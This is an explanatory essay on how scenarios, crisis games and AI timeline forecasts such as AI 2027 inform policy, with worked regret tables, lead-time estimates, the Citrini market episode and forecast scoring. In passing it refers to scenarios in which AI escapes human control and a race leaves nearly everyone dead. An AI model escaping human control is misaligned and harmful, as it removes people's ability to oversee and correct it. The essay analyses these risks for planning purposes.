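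A direct test would be simple. An experimenter could randomly assign 200 officials to two equal groups. One group would play an AI crisis game for two hours, and the other would spend that time reading and discussing the same briefing. Everyone would then estimate the probabilities of 20 events over the following year, and the experimenter would compare the groups' Brier scores. The discussion group is essential because two hours of thinking about AI might help people even without a game.

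### If a scenario is not meant to be probable

Defenders of scenarios can reply that these criticisms treat scenarios as forecasts, whereas scenario planning, according to *Comparing Political Futures*, claims to offer several possible futures. A very unlikely story can still expose an assumption that nobody had noticed, as Shell's "three-miracles" scenario did. Tversky and Kahneman agree that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way of judging probability.

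The defence accurately describes what the writers intend, but readers form beliefs about probability anyway. Tetlock's experts knew they were only imagining possibilities, and their estimates still rose. A note saying a scenario is not a prediction may therefore do little to stop people treating it as one. *AI 2027* was also an attempt to predict what would happen, so the defence applies less to it than to the British government's five scenarios.

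Scenarios can be used to find questions for ordinary forecasting to answer. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes such a proposal by Tetlock and J. Peter Scoblic, who consider scenarios too broad to be useful by themselves and forecasts too narrow. They suggest forecasting "meaningful signposts", events that would show which scenario the world is moving towards. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening by next summer if AI is about to automate AI research, and a 20% chance if progress is about to stall. Someone who thought the two futures equally likely, and ruled out any others, should move to 75% for the first if the event happens, and to 33% if it doesn't. The scenarios suggest what to look for, but the probabilities determine how much to change one's estimate, however gripping the story is.

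Researchers could also measure whether scenarios expose hidden assumptions by asking people to list what a plan depends on before and after an exercise. Outsiders who don't know which list is which could then judge whether the new items are important. For AI exercises, the evidence is mostly reports from participants and organisers. Steven Adler wrote that a crisis simulation had changed how he thought about AI risk, and the facilitators of Intelligence Rising became more worried about a war over AI.

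These people may well have learned something, but a changed mind is not evidence of better judgement. Tetlock's experts also changed their minds, and their forecasts got worse. Reports are more useful when they contain a specific point that others can check for themselves. For example, an engineer can assess one RAND group's warning about compromised telephone networks, or the AI Futures Project's finding that its treaty needed new verification technology.

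The measured results from Tetlock and Green come from politics, economics and business disputes rather than AI. A paper in *Risk Analysis*, included in Tetlock's list of publications (2025), covers how people update their beliefs in debates about AI risk. It tested adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, rather than scenarios or games. AI would suit such tests because new models, test scores and revenue figures arrive every few months, so researchers would not have to wait decades for answers.

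## What can decision-makers do with a scenario, a game or a date?

A government preparing for powerful AI usually has to start before it knows when that AI will arrive, or whether it will. In August 2026 the median dates that the AI Futures Project's three forecasters gave for the same milestone were up to 26 months apart, and other experts expected broader milestones decades later. Planners in older fields face the same difficulty. For example, a city has to choose the size of a new reservoir without knowing how much rain will fall there in 2060.

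*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends robust decision-making for such problems. Planners start with the plans and use computer models to test each one in many possible futures. They look for what the bad results have in common and try to change the plan so that it copes. Planners more usually start from a best estimate of the future and choose the plan that performs best in it. Analysts at RAND use robust decision-making for water, energy and coastal planning, where people may disagree about the probabilities and even about which actions cause which results.

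In this invented example, the figures are the total cost of each plan in billions of dollars, including any damage it doesn't prevent.

| Plan | AI automates AI research in 2027 | It does so in 2032 | Progress stalls | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 20 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Steady preparation | 35 | 15 | 8 | 15 |
| Wait | 100 | 40 | 0 | 80 |

A plan's regret in a given future is its cost minus the cost of the best plan for that future. In the first future, waiting costs $100 billion and the best plan, a crash programme, costs $20 billion, so waiting has a regret of $80 billion. Steady preparation has the smallest worst-case regret.

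The date still matters, but a much rougher estimate is enough. If the 2032 and stall futures are equally likely, the crash programme has the lowest average cost only when the chance of the 2027 future is above about 52%. If the 2027 and 2032 futures are equally likely, waiting has the lowest average cost only when the chance of a stall is above about 85%. Officials who disagree about the exact year may still agree that both probabilities are below these thresholds.

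The answer depends on the costs in the table and on which futures people thought to include. AI Futures Project showed how easily a single story can omit important futures, after a reader wrote a version of *AI 2027* in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delayed AI. If each of these events had a 30% chance, a writer who always chose the most likely outcome would leave out all three. But if they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be 66% (1 − 0.7³). Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, recommends using several models and developing solutions with the public as well as experts, which should make missing futures easier to notice.

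### Riding out the transition

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, apply this thinking to AI. Language models drafted most of the text under the direction of the RAND researchers, who checked and revised it. They recommend that governments invest in technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track trends, and forums for international coordination, because these would be useful whether transformative AI came in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety rules make sense mainly if it comes soon, while a wait-and-see policy on jobs makes sense only if it comes late.

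In April 2026, RAND published *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). Frelinger and Mueller argue that the US should concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI takes, rather than on winning the race or slowing it. They want the US to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as these change.

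The idea comes from the Cold War. A country that could lose all its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack had a reason to fire at the first warning, while one with missiles hidden in submarines could wait and find out what was happening. Similarly, a country whose AI industry could survive sabotage would have less reason to panic when a rival announced a breakthrough, and the rival would gain less by attacking. Backup power and well-defended data centres would also help against ordinary cyberattacks, so spending on them would not be wasted if AGI took decades. Jackson (2026) makes a related argument in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management are part of competing well in AI.

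The strategy would fail if being first brought an overwhelming and lasting advantage. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous critique, argues that if AI improved itself quickly enough, a country that had protected all its data centres might only postpone its defeat. The critique also doubts that the strategy would need few resources, since spreading out and protecting infrastructure diverts engineers and computing power from innovation. The first objection matters more, and a robust decision-making exercise would aim to find this kind of weakness. Analysts could then ask how large a lead would make resilience useless, and what extra protection might help in that case.

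### Signposts and contingency plans

Some measures are too expensive or disruptive to start without a sign that they are necessary. Planners can draw up contingency plans for these measures and agree on signposts, observable events that would prompt them to act. In the Robot Insurgency games, for example, Smith and colleagues found that players wanted a detailed response plan before the crisis.

Different plans need different indicators. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI can do in tests, because a model that can help design a dangerous virus is a concern even before anyone sells it. Help for workers can wait until effects on jobs and wages are measurable, but the government has to build the payment and retraining systems beforehand. Support for research should continue steadily, because stopping and restarting it with every new forecast would be costly.

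Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering any plan that assumes transformative AI will arrive late if AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. But they warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests meant to stay difficult for years, and no single achievement of this kind changed policy dramatically.

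Part of the difficulty is deciding whether a signpost has appeared. If Anthropic's index of the research work that AI leads kept rising as fast as it did between February and August 2026, it would pass 50% around February 2027. The company could then say that AI was leading most of the work under human oversight, and a sceptic could reply that this was not what "substantially automated" meant. A government that wanted to act at 50% would need to agree now on a definition and on who does the measuring.

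Signposts can also become outdated quickly. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues listed FrontierMath among the tests where leading models were still well below expert level, and by September models had scored 94% on it. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought benchmarks were a poor guide to strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether AI could automate large parts of research, work independently for long periods or change military outcomes.

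In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, Chen (2026) derives eleven predictions about the economy and states what would disprove them. Chen is concerned about a spiral in which companies replace workers with AI, the workers spend less, and other companies respond to falling sales by replacing more workers. The scenario is a stress test rather than a forecast, and in Chen's model, enough new kinds of work would prevent the spiral.

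Chen expects companies to stop hiring before they cut jobs or wages. A hiring freeze is hard to see because nobody loses a job, so a government that waited for unemployment to rise would act late. Job advertisements might give an earlier warning, but they also fall in ordinary downturns. A sensible plan could start cheap preparations when job advertisements fall, then release the money when rising unemployment gives a clearer sign.

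### Will a safeguard be ready in time?

A signpost or a forecast helps only if it comes long enough before the event for a response to work. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 dates for the Automated Coder allow a rough estimate of that lead time.

Suppose a government needs 18 months to build a laboratory that can test AI systems before companies use them internally. If work had started in August 2026, the laboratory would be ready in February 2028. A simpler measure, such as requiring companies to report dangerous test results, might take six months and be ready in February 2027. The table shows the chance that an Automated Coder arrives before each measure is ready, based on the percentiles from Lifland and colleagues.

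| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Six-month measure is too late | 18-month measure is too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | Just over 10% | More than 50% |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | Just over 10% | 10–50% |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | Less than 10% | 10–50% |

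If the probability is spread evenly between the published percentiles, the laboratory has roughly a 54% chance of being too late on Kokotajlo's forecast, 32% on Halstead's and 20% on Lifland's.

If the government can afford both measures, it should probably start both. If it has to choose, the better choice can depend on the forecast. For example, the reporting rule might do 60% as much good as the laboratory, with neither doing any good if it is late. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the laboratory has a 46% chance of being ready in time and the rule has about an 86% chance. The rule is then better, because its expected benefit is 52% (0.86 × 0.6) of what the laboratory would achieve if ready in time, compared with 46% for the laboratory. On Lifland's forecast, the laboratory is clearly better, at about 80% compared with at most 60% for the rule.

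The forecasters agree much more closely about the effect of delay. If work on the laboratory started six months later, it would be ready in August 2028, and the chance of being too late would rise to 62%, 42% and 28% on the three forecasts. Each increase is between eight and ten percentage points, even though the medians are up to 26 months apart, so an official can use this result without deciding which forecaster to believe.

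Acting too early also has costs. Suppose that starting the laboratory now costs an extra $20 million because some of the equipment will be out of date before anyone needs it. If starting now lowers the risk of being late by eight to ten percentage points, it is worthwhile if being late would cost more than about $200–260 million, which is a low threshold for a safeguard against a major disaster.

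A strict licensing law is harder to justify, because it might cost companies billions of dollars in its first six months, and the break-even figure would rise in proportion. Sarma and colleagues point out that premature rules can favour large companies over start-ups and block defensive uses of AI, and that nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. They also note that reasoning from a possible catastrophe can, if taken to extremes, justify almost any spending. One compromise is to draft the law and train the inspectors now, but bring the rules into force only when a signpost appears. This shortens the remaining lead time without imposing the full cost.

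The deadline in these figures is the arrival of the Automated Coder, which isn't itself the disaster, so a laboratory that opened three months later might still catch a dangerous system, especially if takeoff were slow. The dates also depend on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would allow more time.

In November the same forecasters predicted that a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, would arrive in 2027. An 18-month project begun that month would finish in May 2028, probably too late by that forecast, while a six-month measure would be ready in May 2027. Zvi advises preparing for superintelligence in 2027 but also having a fallback if it takes longer. This suggests starting quick measures immediately while keeping slower ones, since the slower ones would be valuable if the November forecasts prove wrong.

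### AI 2027 in Washington

Within a few weeks of its release, almost a million people had visited the *AI 2027* website, and members of the team had given talks at OpenAI, Harvard and the Federation of American Scientists. According to Axios, Vice President JD Vance read the scenario. Vance also mentioned it in an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat.

Readers of the interview disagreed about what Vance had learned. Some were encouraged that he did not immediately dismiss the idea of slowing down if AI threatened to escape human control. Others thought people in Washington had mostly taken the scenario as a warning about competition with China. Both could be right, since the scenario includes both a loss of control and a race, and a reader can worry more about one of them.

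Gary Marcus goes further in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, arguing that podcasts promoted the scenario with little dissent, that many of its talking points turned up in Washington, and that such material works as marketing for AI companies. The shared talking points are weak evidence of influence because they are older than the scenario. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a 2021 report from a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive. The report warned about China's progress in AI, called for much more military spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment, and helped shape later policy. *AI 2027* may still have strengthened the existing idea of a race in 2025.

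Showing that the scenario improved a decision is harder still. Vance's reading of it is good evidence that it reached a powerful person. To conclude that it helped, we would need to know what he did differently as a result and why that was better, but Axios mentions no such decision.

### A market reacts to a story

The clearest example of a scenario moving people to act comes from the stock market. On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written as a memo from June 2028. According to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the memo describes an America in which AI has replaced large numbers of office workers. Unemployment is 10.2%, the S&P 500 share index has fallen by 38%, and well-paid people who lost their jobs can no longer pay their mortgages.

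The memo was labelled a scenario, not a prediction, but shares fell the next day. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* reports falls of 1.7% in the Dow Jones, 1% in the S&P 500 and 1.1% in the Nasdaq. IBM's shares had their worst day since 2000, according to The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026).

Other news also worried investors that day. TheStreet Pro notes that most of the financial media blamed President Trump's efforts to preserve his tariffs, though its own columnist thought fear of AI did more damage. New AI products had been hurting software shares for weeks. The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, says only that the memo may have played a role.

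Individual companies' share prices provide better evidence than the indexes. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that shares in Uber, DoorDash, Mastercard and Visa, all named in the memo, soon fell. The Independent's *Doomsday AI report goes viral* (2026) puts DoorDash's fall at 6.6%, 5.6 percentage points more than the S&P 500's on the Monday. Tariffs are unlikely to explain why a food delivery service fell so much more than the index. Comparing the named companies with similar ones that the memo left out would be an even better test.

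None of this shows that the sellers were right. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, soon replied that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year before. It also argued that money saved on wages stays in the economy, as lower prices or as profits that somebody spends, invests or pays in tax. Replacing office workers quickly would also require far more computing power, and its rising price could make people cheaper again. These are good objections to a forecast of rapid collapse, but they are weaker against a forecast of a slower problem, in which output grows while wages stagnate, as happened in Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries.

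Selling might still have been reasonable if share prices had not reflected even a small chance of such a crisis. But the memo was a story about the future, and investors could have considered the same possibility a week earlier. Heath Terry, an analyst at Citi, thought the reaction showed how few firm convictions investors had about AI.

Later that week the payments company Block announced that it would cut 40% of its staff, and its shares rose by nearly 14% the next day. Fortune (2026) remarks that the chief executive's letter could have come from the memo. But a company is unlikely to plan such a large cut in four days, so the resemblance is better evidence that Citrini had described something executives were already considering than that the memo caused the layoffs.

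The memo was meant to provoke investors, technology leaders and policymakers into action, and it had some success. But we can't tell from one day's share prices whether the action was wise.

### Forecasts that change their subject

A forecast about people can change what they do. Moore's law, for example, began as an observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. The industry then used it as a baseline for planning, and chip companies invested to keep pace with it because they expected their competitors to do so. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", as quoted by Sarma and colleagues.

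Predictions of early AGI could work in the same way by attracting money and talented researchers. A prediction that the first country to build AGI will dominate the world is riskier, because it gives every country a reason to hurry and neglect safety. Two governments that believe it may race even if it is false. Frelinger and Mueller regard this expectation as the driving force behind an all-out race.

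A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues predicted a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and, in the same post, urged the industry to pause. If companies followed the advice, the milestone would probably not arrive that year, and the forecast would look wrong because the warning had worked.

Both effects can happen at once. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if there is no slowdown, and that there is a 10% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it. The overall chance is 54%. If a widely read forecast raises the chance of a slowdown to 30%, the overall chance falls to 42%. If the forecast also makes companies race, so that the chance without a slowdown rises to 70%, the overall chance is 49%. The milestone is then less likely than it was before the forecast, but more dangerous if it arrives,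 because companies have been racing.

Critics of *AI 2027* think its larger effect is to encourage racing. In their view, officials will conclude from it that China is close behind, and companies can use it to advertise how powerful their products will be. Its authors can reply that nearly everyone dies in the ending where the race continues, and that their later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, recommends a deal with China. Daniel Kokotajlo told Semafor that the plan was meant as careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that he hoped others would turn it into something more compelling. He told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right policy even if the audience would probably not listen.

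This is a fair defence of publishing an honest forecast, but readers may still accept the dates and reject the advice. The forecasters can reduce that risk, but not remove it, by stating their recommendation next to the prediction, as they did in November.

### Scoring a forecast that assumes no slowdown

The AI Futures Project forecasts what would happen if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. This is useful to decision-makers because an official deciding whether to support a pause needs to know what would happen without one. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about forecasts in general, that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening is little help in judging whether a particular policy would change that chance.

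The same condition makes the forecast hard to score. Without a slowdown, anyone can check whether the milestone arrived on time. But if a slowdown comes first, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. People will also disagree about what counts as a "substantial deliberate slowdown". A company might hold back a model for three months over safety concerns, or a government might restrict chip exports for trade reasons. If forecasters could decide afterwards whether such events counted, they could excuse almost any miss.

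The scoring can also be unfair to the forecasters. Suppose AI is technically on course to reach the milestone in 60 of 100 possible versions of the next year, so a forecast of 60% is exactly right. Suppose also that rapid progress alarms governments, and they impose a slowdown in 30 of those 60 cases but in none of the other 40. The graders then exclude the 30 cases with a slowdown. The milestone arrives in 30 of the remaining 70, or 43%, which makes the 60% forecast look overconfident.

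A bet avoids some of these arguments because it depends only on the outcome, not the reason for it. The AI Futures Project has a $100 bet with Diego Basch, who says that AI will not reach the group's superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Basch would win if a treaty stopped AI development in 2027, even if the group had been right about the technology.

Forecasters could make their record easier to judge by publishing two probabilities, one that assumes no slowdown and one that allows for the possibility. Graders could score the second whatever governments did. For the first, forecasters could name an outside judge in advance and define what would count as a slowdown, such as a legal limit on training runs that stayed in force for at least six months. They could also predict what AI will be able to do every few months, so that graders could check some predictions before any slowdown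 began.
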